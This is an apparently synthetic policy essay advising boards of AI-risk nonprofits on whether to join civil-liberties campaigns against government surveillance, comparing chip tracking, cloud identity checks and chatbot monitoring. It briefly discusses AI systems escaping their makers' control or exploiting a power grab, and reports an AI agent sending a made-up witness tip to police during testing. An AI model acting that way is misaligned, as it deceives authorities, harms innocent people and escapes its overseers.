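Precedent is one thing that persists from one administration to the next. If buying data is legal and routine under one president, the next can use it without making any new decision, and an official who would refuse an illegal order has no such grounds to refuse this one. AI companies are in the same position. The Pentagon wants its suppliers to accept "all lawful purposes", so it could not demand any use that Congress had forbidden. Until Congress acts, a company that objects has to refuse on its own account and may face the same consequences as Anthropic.

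Courts, inspectors and agency lawyers also persist, and they slow down abuses and create records of them. The fall in the FBI's recorded searches for Americans suggests that rules change what agencies do when the agencies accept them. Hadshar worries that such checks developed at human speed, and in a podcast that Qureshi introduces, she asks what happens if somebody can get around them with a vast and fast AI workforce. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* starts from a similar fear and concludes that democracies should strengthen their protections now, because a seizure of power could happen quickly or in secret.

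The strongest form of the reply rests on technical infrastructure, but it supports some laws much better than others. Nobody can search records that were never made or have been deleted, so limits on what companies collect, or how long they keep it, constrain even a government that ignores the law. AI makes these limits more valuable because it can look back through old records. A ban on government purchases does less, because brokers would still hold the data and a later government could buy or seize it. But the ban would keep agencies from building the systems and contracts that make purchased data useful, so a new government would need time to build them. A warrant rule does even less, because the messages are already in the government's databases and the rule only governs who may read them. Both changes that campaigners asked for in the March and June letters are therefore among the weaker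 protections against a lawless government.

The reply works well if democracy erodes gradually and badly if someone seizes power suddenly. Gradual erosion is a serious possibility. Qureshi reports that Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy. In that case, the government might never throw out the old laws all at once, and officials would go on obeying at least some of them.

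### The view that loss of control is a separate problem

Many people in frontier-risk groups worry mainly about loss of control, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Surveillance law does not address this problem. A warrant rule does not change how a company trains a model, how well it tests the model or whether the model can escape from the company's computers. If a company builds the kind of system that ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI campaign against, and loses control of it, the rules on who may buy location data will no longer matter. Someone who holds this view can still support privacy laws as a citizen.

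One answer is that the two dangers have common causes. Hadshar argues that some of the conditions that would let an AI system seize power would also let the people who control AI do so. Alignment audits, which check whether a system is really pursuing its intended goals, help with both. Anyone who uses AI to take power against the wishes of most people also has to trust the AI and cannot bring in many people to check it, which would give a system with goals of its own a good opportunity to pursue them.

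These are good reasons for a frontier-risk group to work on the concentration of power, but not yet to work on surveillance law. Hadshar lists measures that could help, including training AI to follow the law, auditing models for secret loyalties, tighter security at AI companies, wider access to the best systems and protection for whistleblowers. The list does not include limits on government surveillance, but it does include the terms of contracts between AI companies and governments, which the February letter from The Alliance for Secure AI and its two partners addressed. That letter is closer to this line of research than the two letters on Section 702.

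Hadshar also thinks that, for now, most people should keep the problem in mind but leave direct work on it to those well placed to do it, because clumsy efforts could backfire. For example, she says more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Many frontier-risk groups are asking the government to take more control over AI, so they have their own reason to care about limits on the state.

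Some of this disagreement is about what a group's founders meant by catastrophe. If the group's charter or strategy already includes lasting tyranny as a catastrophe, surveillance can fall within its mission, and the board can then consider how strong the connection is. If the documents mention only extinction or loss of control, the group needs another link between surveillance and its mission, such as the need for whistleblowers and reporters who can expose what AI companies do. A board should not widen its definition of catastrophe in the same week it receives a letter to sign.

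### Writing the route in one sentence

Before the board votes, somebody should write one sentence that runs from the proposed law to the catastrophe it is supposed to make less likely. The members should then ask which part of the sentence is weakest. For three requests that groups made in 2026, the sentences might read as follows:

- **Ban on data purchases:** "If agencies cannot buy location data, officials who want to crush the opposition will lack a ready means of finding its organizers, so the opposition can survive until voters or courts remove those officials." The weakest part is that officials will lack the means, because the brokers still have the data.
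- **Warrant rule:** "If officials need a court order to read Americans' messages, they cannot use foreign intelligence files against their critics, so the critics can keep organizing." The weakest part is that officials who want to misuse the files will obey the rule.
- **Hearings on the Pentagon's AI contracts:** "If Congress learns what the Pentagon requires of AI companies, it can forbid uses that would let a few officials control the public, before the military depends on them." The weakest part is that Congress will act on what it learns.

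If most members doubt that the weakest part would hold, the mission does not justify the position. If they think it would hold often enough to matter, they should try replacing the surveillance law in the sentence with another protection for democracy, such as independent courts or fair elections. If the sentence works just as well, the group has a reason to defend democracy in general but still has to explain why it would start with surveillance.

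A group may sign a letter that fails this test, perhaps as a favor to an ally. Its minutes should then record the reason, so that nobody later cites the signature as proof that surveillance is part of the mission.

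## Checking for conflict with safety proposals that need monitoring

A group that has decided surveillance falls within its mission should next compare the letter it has been asked to sign with the safety measures it supports that involve monitoring people. If the two conflict, a hostile staffer can use the conflict to make the group look insincere.

### What EFF told Congress

Guariglia (2026), a senior policy analyst at EFF, testified to a House cybersecurity subcommittee on 4 June. Like Amodei, he warned that AI makes surveillance cheap. For example, a language model could infer that somebody belongs to a particular mosque if they visit its website, respond to its posts and have their phone there during services. He asked Congress to ban government purchases of personal data and to reform Section 702. Frontier-risk groups made similar requests in March and June.

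He did not mention identity checks for cloud customers, chip tracking, DNA screening or treaty inspections. The hearing was about AI and the security of infrastructure, so his silence doesn't show whether he supports or opposes them. He did object to making companies get the government's permission to develop and release powerful models, which many frontier-risk groups want. EFF opposes that requirement and thinks officials can deal with the security risks by fixing their own insecure systems.

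That is a serious disagreement, especially for groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI that want the government to stop some systems from being built. But it concerns how much control the government should have over AI companies, and a rule on releasing models does not require anyone to read private messages. A group can consistently agree with EFF about Section 702 and disagree with EFF about model releases.

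### The monitoring proposals

Groups differ in which of these measures they support, so each board should start with what its own group has published. The table lists the measures roughly in order of how many people they affect, from fewest to most.

| Proposal | Who or what is under watch | Who does the watching | Data kept | Legal process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection under a treaty limiting AI training | Large data centers | International inspectors or other governments | Number of chips, power use, perhaps the type of computing | The treaty and the national law that carries it out |
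| Location checks on AI chips | Exported chips and the firms that hold them | The firms, which report problems to the Commerce Department | Location, signs of tampering or diversion | A condition of the export license |
| Screening of DNA orders | Customers of DNA manufacturers, mostly laboratories | The manufacturer | The sequence ordered, the buyer's identity | The manufacturer's terms, or a law requiring the check |
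| Identity checks on cloud customers, as the US proposed in 2024 | Every new customer, and foreign ones in detail | The cloud provider, which reports some of them to the Commerce Department | Names, payment details, phone numbers, internet addresses | No subpoena or court order |
| Developers' monitoring of chats | Everyone who uses the model | The developer's software, then its staff | Chats and account details | The developer's terms, with no court order for emergency referrals to police |

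### Data centers, chips and DNA

Training one of the most capable models takes so many specialized chips and so much electricity that inspectors under the kind of treaty MIRI argues for could concentrate on a limited number of sites. They would not need to know what ordinary people say or where they go, though operators would worry about trade secrets and governments would dislike having a rival's inspectors on their soil. American law has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which lets international inspectors enter a US plant with the owner's consent or, if the owner refuses, with a warrant.

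The monitoring required would depend on the treaty's terms. If it covered clusters of a few dozen chips, inspectors would need access to university departments and small companies. If it also restricted research into cheaper training methods, somebody would have to track what scientists were working on and whom they told, which would be surveillance of people. A group that supports a treaty should know which version it is supporting.

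Location checks on chips are meant to stop smuggling. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The bill would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would give exporters 180 days to add this and require license holders to tell the Commerce Department if a chip had been diverted, tampered with or found in the wrong place.

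In the method the Action Fund favors, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometers away. A chip that keeps replying too slowly may have been moved. The timing cannot show which room the chip is in, what it is computing or for whom.

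The Action Fund says that this protects privacy "without enabling government surveillance". That seems right for chips in data centers, since the companies themselves prove where the chips are and can choose periodic on-site audits instead. It would no longer be right if the rule covered chips in personal computers, because tracking a laptop means tracking its owner. PolicyRisk also describes a later program of stronger protections, and a group should find out what those are before repeating the Action Fund's assurance.

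The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced the chip-tracking bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the bill was likely to go into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. A frontier-risk group could therefore lobby to put chip tracking in the defense bill while signing a letter to keep the renewal of Section 702 out. The two positions are compatible, because chip tracking does not give the government access to anyone's messages, but the group should be ready to explain this.

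Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checking that the buyer is a real laboratory. People who worry about AI and biological weapons value this screening because somebody who used a model to design a pathogen would still need to get the DNA made. The records could expose a laboratory's unpublished research, so the rules on storing them matter. But the records would reveal little about anyone's private life unless screeners started collecting data on buyers that had nothing to do with the order.

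### Cloud accounts

Identity checks for cloud customers are modeled on the "know your customer" rule in banking. A foreign group that cannot buy AI chips may be able to rent them over the internet. Under a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in early 2024, cloud providers would have to identify their foreign customers and report transactions that could result in the training of certain AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024).

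The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024) made the fullest civil-liberties critique of the rule. CDT supported the aim of stopping foreign attackers from using American servers, but objected to both halves.

CDT objected on legal grounds to the reporting requirement. Providers would have had to give the Commerce Department a customer's name, address, means of payment and internet address whenever they knew of a transaction that could lead to a foreigner training a large model useful for cyberattacks. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that limits what phone and internet companies may hand over, generally requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant for such records. CDT also thought the trigger for reporting was far too vague, because the proposal covered models that could help write disinformation, which would include almost every system that generates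 text.

Its other objection was to the record-keeping, which would have affected many more people. To find the foreign customers, a provider would have to ask every new customer for evidence of being American. Foreigners can get driver's licenses too, so many people would end up sending a passport or green card. Providers would probably keep copies to show auditors. For foreign customers, they would have to keep names, payment details, phone numbers and the time of every login until two years after the account closed or was last used. CDT said this could endanger people such as journalists and dissidents.

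Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* adds that such stores of data attract government demands as well as hackers. Commerce could reply that a provider cannot tell a foreign military from a student without asking both who they are. That is true, but it only justifies asking, not keeping everyone's details for years.

The 2024 rule resembles the data broker loophole, which the March and June letters asked Congress to close. The rule would have let an agency get protected records by regulation, without the legal process that the same 1986 law requires. A group that signed the March letter and supports the rule as written is therefore inconsistent about whether agencies should be able to get protected records without that process.

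### Private chats

AI developers look for misuse by scanning what their users write. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company does this for violence. Automated tools flag signs of danger in content and behavior, and trained staff read the flagged conversations in context. Staff can ban the user, who may appeal. If staff find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company tells the police.

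Frontier-risk groups worry more about biological weapons and cyberattacks than about shootings, but a developer looking for signs of either must also have software examine ordinary conversations to find the dangerous ones.

The best argument for this monitoring is a case in which it failed to prevent a mass shooting. In June 2025 OpenAI's system flagged an account, a human reviewed it, and the company banned the user. It did not call the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government that the company had since loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. Users no longer have to mention a target, a means and a time before staff can refer them, and the company would have reported this account under the new rules.

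Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, says OpenAI's investigators wanted to report far more users than the 15 to 30 the company typically referred each year. The company's lawyers argued for more privacy, and OpenAI warned that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

The number has since risen sharply. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). At that pace it would make over 800 a year, about 27 to 53 times the earlier figure, though the comparison is rough because the earlier figure comes from a newspaper's sources and the new one from the company. OpenAI gave no breakdown by place or outcome, so nobody outside the company can tell how many referrals prevented violence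 and how many sent police to the home of someone writing fiction. It plans to publish its first report on this work in early 2027.

Mistakes can have serious consequences. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* gives an armed police call-out in Strasbourg as one of three examples of the stakes, and says that companies disclose almost nothing about their criteria, volumes and error rates. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* reports that a Florida woman who had reportedly used Claude like a diary faces charges after Anthropic flagged her conversations and contacted the police. The article also reports that one of Anthropic's AI agents sent a made-up witness tip to a police website during testing.

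Once a company stores chats, other people can get access to them. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI pays contractors to read some. Stanford CIS (2025) describes a case in which investigators who had two prompts used a warrant to find out who had typed them and get details of that person's other conversations. EFF wants investigators to need a warrant for all chat logs, as they had in this case. EFF also wants companies to resist bulk demands and publish the number of requests they receive.

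A company doesn't need a court order to report someone on its own initiative. As CDT notes, the 1986 act has an exception for emergencies with an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Congress wrote it for email and phone records, and it suits a threatened shooting better than a biological plot, which could take months. A group that wanted companies to report people in the early stages of making a pathogen would probably need a wider exception, which would weaken the protection that civil-liberties groups defend.

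A legal duty to monitor could make the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement apply to scanning by companies. The amendment restricts the government, and generally does not cover a company that chooses to scan its own service. If Congress ordered companies to scan, though, courts could treat them as agents of the government. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) quotes Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union, who expects more lawsuits over what companies have to report.

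The demand can arise quickly. Geist (2026), in *The Privacy and Surveillance Risks of AI Chatbot Reporting to Police*, describes how news of the shooting in Canada turned into a debate about regulating AI within about ten days. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which a Canadian civil-liberties group republished, argues that vague duties and fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue would push companies to report too much. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* argues for voluntary standards that companies develop with police and health professionals, on the grounds that a strict duty to report would change what an AI company is. But OpenAI set its own rules in 2025, and under those rules nobody called the police. Voluntary standards need at least an outside check on whether companies follow them.

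Monitoring data centers differs from monitoring a population. Reading private chats with AI chatbots is close to monitoring a population, since hundreds of millions of people use them and tell them things they would not tell a friend. The signers of the Section 702 letters object to government access without court approval, and a company does not give the government access by refusing to help with a bioweapon or closing the user's account. The conflict begins when the company passes on what it read, and it grows if the law requires the company to monitor chats.

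### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most far-reaching case for monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He calls a world vulnerable if, at some level of technology, devastation is almost certain unless that world has left its "semi-anarchic default condition".

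The world is roughly in that condition now. Police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes in secret, and no global authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives vary so much that somebody will probably use whatever weapon exists. If one person could destroy a city with materials from a hardware store, punishing the culprit would come too late, so the police would have to stop every attempt. Bostrom concludes that to be generally able to survive such discoveries, we would need much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

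In a talk with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, Nick Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras whose recordings AI would check. But he told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It describes the argument as a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The hypothesis is also conditional and is not a claim that there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

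Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. The danger depends on how many people would cause one as well as on how many could. After weighing the costs and benefits of worldwide real-time surveillance, Brewer concludes that it is not a good idea as things stand. Defenders of Bostrom can answer that one person is enough if the weapon is cheap and powerful enough.

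A second reply is that frontier-risk groups connect surveillance to their mission by arguing that it makes permanent dictatorship more likely, since a system that would catch every terrorist would also catch every dissident. A group can take both terrorism and dictatorship seriously, but it can't make that argument to Congress while supporting a version of Bostrom's remedy unless it explains why its version would be safe.

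For AI, the amount of monitoring needed depends largely on whether dangerous systems stay expensive to build. As long as they need big data centers, governments can monitor the data centers and leave everyone else alone. If a dangerous model could run on a laptop, controlling its use would require monitoring laptops. Groups that want early limits on training can fairly call those limits an alternative to mass surveillance, because they would take effect before dangerous models had spread. But if dangerous models spread despite the limits, that argument fails, and the same groups would face pressure to support much more intrusive monitoring.

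### A consistency test

A board can put four questions to any monitoring proposal it supports.

1. **How many people would somebody watch?** Count everyone whose data the watcher collects, including the people it has no interest in.
2. **Does the government need a warrant or something equivalent?** An independent person, usually a judge, should have to approve before officials see a named individual's records.
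3. **Can anyone reuse the data?** Find out whether records collected to prevent a catastrophe could later help with deportations, tax cases or leak investigations, and how long the watcher keeps them.
4. **Who audits it?** Somebody outside the system should be able to check its errors and publish the results.

The board should use the first answer to decide how strict to be about the others. It can accept a weak answer to one of them if the proposal affects a few companies, but not if it affects millions of people.

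Huddleston (2026) offers a model for the third question in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. She notes that the law limits census data to the purposes for which the government collected it. A safety proposal could include the same restriction.

**Location checks on chips pass**, as long as they cover only chips in data centers. They track equipment that a limited number of companies hold. No judge approves the reports, but they contain a machine's location and no information about individuals, so a warrant would protect little. Customs officials might reuse the data in smuggling cases, but stopping smuggling is the bill's purpose. The checks do less well on auditing. The bill allows audits of the companies, but a group should also ask for public figures on how often the checks wrongly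 report that a chip has moved.

**The 2024 cloud rule fails this check.** It was aimed at a few foreign developers, but providers would have had to question every new customer and keep detailed records on every foreign one. Officials would have received some of those records without a subpoena or court order. CDT warned that the retained data would attract hackers, and asked Commerce to require providers to destroy Americans' identity documents promptly after checking them. Auditors could have checked whether providers were collecting enough information, but that would not have helped customers whose information was wrongly collected. If Commerce had limited the checks to purchases of enough computing power to train a frontier model, the rule would have affected far fewer customers.

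### What to do about a conflict

The best response is usually to amend the proposal. CDT's comment amounts to a list of amendments to the cloud rule. Commerce could drop the mandatory reports, or require them only from providers that the 1986 act does not cover, and it could keep less data for a shorter time. A group that adopts those changes would still get identity checks on the buyers it worries about, and a court would be less likely to strike down the rule.

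Chat monitoring is harder to reconcile with a campaign against surveillance, because software has to scan everyone's messages for it to work. US federal law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, but does not require them to search for it. A group working on catastrophic AI risk could ask for the same rule for biological weapons, along with published figures on referrals and errors and a requirement that police get a warrant before seeing anything beyond the flagged conversation. Some conflict would remain, and the group should admit it.

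If the group cannot change its proposal, it can narrow its position on surveillance. For example, a group that supports scanning by AI developers should not sign a statement that nobody may read private messages without a warrant, but it could sign one limited to government agencies. It can ask the organizer to change the wording, or sign only letters that make a single demand it fully accepts, such as a ban on government purchases of data. It should tell the organizer about its own monitoring proposals before signing, so that its allies do not hear about them from an opponent.

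A group should stay out if its board finds Bostrom's argument convincing and expects to support much broader monitoring within a few years, because it would be signing a principle it plans to abandon. A group should also stay out if it is campaigning for a measure that fails the test and can't fix the measure before the letter is due. It can sign the next letter once it has fixed the measure.

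## Estimating what allies and credibility a position would bring

If a position on surveillance fits the mission and does not contradict the group's own proposals, the board can ask what the group would gain by taking it. There is little evidence for the two benefits that people who favor signing usually hope for: that critics will stop accusing the group of ignoring present harms, and that civil-liberties groups will later help with AI legislation.

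### The charge of distraction

Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive, and a *Washington Post* article that described the danger as "purely hypothetical". A committee of Britain's House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, but the committee accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

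Some critics add that talk of catastrophic AI risk serves AI companies. They argue that when a company warns that its future products could end the world, it also advertises how powerful they will be, and that legislators focused on superintelligence have less time for products already on sale. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a version of this argument in *Scientific American* in 2023.

Frontier-risk groups therefore start with a reputation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a former Biden official who said that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". EAs, or effective altruists, belong to a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning and that supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety. When a young AI nonprofit offers to sign a civil-liberties group's letter, the group may know nothing about it beyond this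 reputation.

### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first charge in three online survey experiments with 10,800 members of the public in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

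Participants then rated several possible effects of AI. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing an effect, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter. They rated existential risks clearly below immediate harms on capability and likelihood.

Reading about extinction raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their rating of its capability to cause immediate harms, which should have fallen if the distraction charge were right, rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 points in the third. The increase in the third was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

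One result does fit the charge. Participants in the second experiment who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after the correction. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero. The third experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one from each category. But the evidence is more mixed than the paper's title suggests.

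The experiments count against the idea that individuals become distracted, but they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this distinction. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the distraction charge as refuted, because many critics are worried about institutions: which hearings a committee holds, what foundations pay for and whom regulators hire. Seeing five headlines in an online survey is also different from being exposed to years of campaigning.

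The larger gap for a board is that Hoes and Gilardi did not study how one organization judges another. The director of a civil-liberties group may distrust a frontier-risk group because of its funders, its past statements or its friends in the AI industry, and a survey of the public cannot show whether the frontier-risk group's signature would change her mind. A board can use the study to answer a critic who says its group's publicity makes people care less about present harms, but not to predict that the critic will become an ally.

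Signing a letter would do little to answer the distraction charge, because adding a name to a list of 133 signers takes an afternoon and a critic can reasonably discount it. It would do even less to answer the charge of serving AI companies, since the March and June letters asked Congress to restrain the government. Anthropic's chief executive also supports a ban on data purchases, so a suspicious reader could take the signature as a favor to Anthropic. A group that wants to show its independence from the industry would do better to ask for rules that burden AI companies.

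### Who signed both letters

Twenty organizations and five individuals asked for such rules on 16 September 2026, in a letter to the Senate that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. They wrote that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks, and cited the summer's incidents involving multiple AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts. They asked for enforceable government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models, including before companies use them internally. They also asked Congress to let states go further than federal law.

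This letter is a rough test of whether allies reciprocate. If taking a position on surveillance brings a frontier-risk group support on its own issue, some of the organizations that signed with it in March should also be on the September list. The table compares the two lists for the organizations most relevant to this question.

| Organization | Surveillance letter, 19 March | Frontier AI letter, 16 September |
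|---|---|---|
| The Alliance for Secure AI | Signed | Signed |
| Encode AI | Signed | Signed |
| Future of Life Institute | Signed | Signed |
| Common Cause | Signed | Signed |
| Demand Progress | Signed | Signed, as Demand Progress Action |
| Public Knowledge | Signed | Signed |
| American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) | Signed | Not a signer |
| Brennan Center | Signed | Not a signer |
| Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) | Signed | Not a signer |
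| Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) | Signed | Not a signer |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) | Not a signer | Not a signer |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Not a signer | Signed |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Not a signer | Signed |

The first six rows show the complete overlap. (The Tech Oversight Project, which signed in September, is not the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which signed in March.) Three of the six are frontier-risk groups. The other three are Common Cause, Demand Progress and Public Knowledge, a technology policy nonprofit. These three are about 2 percent of the 130 other organizations that signed in March.

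A frontier-risk group might hope to win the ACLU, CDT and EPIC as allies by taking a position on surveillance, but none of them signed in September. As with the surveillance letters, their absence does not mean that they refused. A privacy group has the same difficulty with a letter about existential risk that an AI safety group has with one about Section 702. EFF's case is slightly different because it has told Congress that it opposes making companies get permission to release powerful models. The September signers did not ask for licenses, but mandatory evaluations are similar enough that EFF might object. A board that hopes to win EFF's support for such rules should read its testimony first.

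The lists do not show whether Common Cause, Demand Progress and Public Knowledge signed in September partly because frontier-risk groups had helped them in March. The lists would be the same if none of the three had considered the March letter.

The organizations probably had their own motives. All three already work on technology or corporate power, so a letter against letting AI companies write their own rules fits their existing work. Common Cause had written to Congress with The Alliance for Secure AI in February, so their relationship is older than the March letter. The summer's incidents also gave organizations across Washington a new reason to worry about advanced AI.

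Thirteen of the 20 organizations that signed in September, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, had signed none of the three surveillance letters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is also one of the 13, and it still signed alongside Common Cause and Public Knowledge. A group evidently does not need a record on surveillance to get these allies.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the June letter on Section 702, provides a second comparison. Rocco's *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI* lists its co-signers, including the Brennan Center, CDT and EPIC. Of all these co-signers, only Common Cause and Demand Progress, again through its Action arm, also signed in September.

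Public lists don't include private help. A civil-liberties lawyer may have introduced someone to a Senate aide or corrected a draft bill without leaving a record. But a board should not rely on benefits it has no evidence for. The best evidence would be an ally saying that the earlier signature mattered, and a director can call to ask whether it did.

### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration came about

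The Future of Life Institute also sought allies by writing a text with them. Its co-founder Max Tegmark invited people from the left, the right, churches and labor unions to a trial meeting in Manhattan and then to New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 people came to New Orleans and that none of them knew who else was invited until they arrived. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The institute's Emilia Javorsky said the organizers kept AI companies out because corporate interests tend to take over such meetings.

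The drafting took longer than the three days. In the institute's own announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) says that the coalition wrote the text over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, missed that meeting but worked on the draft after months of talks with Tegmark. The institute released the final version on 4 March. Its supporters range from Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right to Ralph Nader and the Progressive Democrats of America on the left.

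According to Nguyen, even the least popular position won the approval of 94 percent of attendees. This is less surprising than it sounds, since the institute chose the guests and the workshops had given drafters time to remove anything divisive. Still, it shows that people who disagree about almost everything else can agree on a list of principles about AI.

The result, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has 33 principles. Several deal with freedom and privacy:

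- **Liberty:** AI must not restrict people's freedom, including what they say, how they worship and whom they join with.
- **Data rights and privacy:** people should be able to see, correct and delete their personal data, including in the sets used to train AI and in whatever a system has inferred about them.
- **Psychological privacy:** AI should not be allowed to exploit data about users' mental or emotional states.
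- **Trustworthiness:** AI must be free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests".

None of the Declaration's principles mentions government surveillance, warrants, data brokers or the police. The liberty principle would implicitly cover a government that used AI to track who attends a mosque or a protest, but signers agreed only with the "spirit" of the text. A conservative who wants immigration agents to use facial recognition and a progressive who wants to ban it could both sign. A board therefore cannot cite the Declaration as evidence that the left and right agree on surveillance law.

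The data principle may matter more than it appears to. If Congress gave people a right to delete the data that brokers hold, a lawless government would have less data to buy or seize. A ban on purchases would not reduce what brokers hold. The right to delete would be harder to win, though, because many companies profit from the data.

Support for the Declaration seems to have predicted support for frontier AI rules better than signing the March letter did. The website where the Future of Life Institute displays the Declaration's supporters showed 42 organizations in September 2026, and eight of them signed the letter of 16 September. Two of the eight are frontier-risk groups. The other six are Common Cause, Design It For Us, the Economic Security Project (through its Action arm), the Institute for Family Studies, Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project. The March letter had more than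 three times as many signers, but only three from outside the field signed the September letter.

An organization that endorses a declaration about AI already cares about AI, so it is more likely to sign another letter on the subject even if nobody has courted it. Some of the 42 may also have joined well after March. The American Federation of Teachers signed the March letter, and its president helped write the Declaration, but the union is not on the September list. Even so, a group that wants partners for AI rules will probably find more by working on AI than by signing letters on FISA.

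Joint drafting takes a lot of time, staff and money, though. The principles took months of meetings, and the institute, which has more than 35 staff, also paid for a poll of 1,004 likely voters to test them (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). Most frontier-risk groups could not repeat this, but a small group can still endorse such a text or help to draft a shorter one.

### The case for a broad alliance

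Some people in the field want far more alliances of this kind. One argument is that current harms and the risk of catastrophe both arise because a few AI companies make decisions that affect everyone, with little oversight. People who worry about biased software and people who worry about superintelligence can therefore work together to slow the companies down and expose them to scrutiny, without agreeing on which danger is worse.

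This is a good argument for alliances to restrain AI companies, but it doesn't carry over easily to campaigns against government surveillance. Those campaigns try to restrain the state, while many frontier-risk groups want to give the state more power over AI. A civil-liberties group that fears the FBI and a frontier-risk group that wants federal inspectors in data centers have different opponents, though they can still agree on particular laws.

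A second argument is that extinction risk attracts too few supporters on its own. Transformer reports that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and cites a poll in which every demographic group put existential risk last among its worries about AI. Alex McCoy, then an organizer at the advocacy group Humans First, told the magazine that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. On this view, lawmakers will take up extinction risk only if it is tied to causes that voters already care about.

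Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) support part of this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that extinction messages have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that people become more concerned when campaigners talk about harms closer to their lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people. But their examples are lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, so their work is better evidence for campaigning on everyday harms from AI than on Section 702. They also studied the general public, while a sign-on letter mainly reaches legislators' staff and other nonprofits.

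### When an alliance backfires

Others fear what they call conflationary alliances, in which people unite around a word that each of them understands differently. A parent may take "AI safety" to mean a chatbot that does not encourage a child to harm himself, while MIRI takes it to mean an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. Congress could pass a law on children's chatbots and tell the alliance that it had dealt with AI safety. Limits on chips or training are so drastic that lawmakers will probably accept them only if they understand the reason for them, and partners who joined over something else will not explain it.

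The word "privacy" causes the same problem. Almost everyone in a coalition can support it, but some members want a warrant rule for the FBI, while others also want to stop AI developers from reading private chats. A frontier-risk group that supports scanning chats for biological weapons can support only the first demand, and its partners in a general privacy campaign may feel betrayed when they find out.

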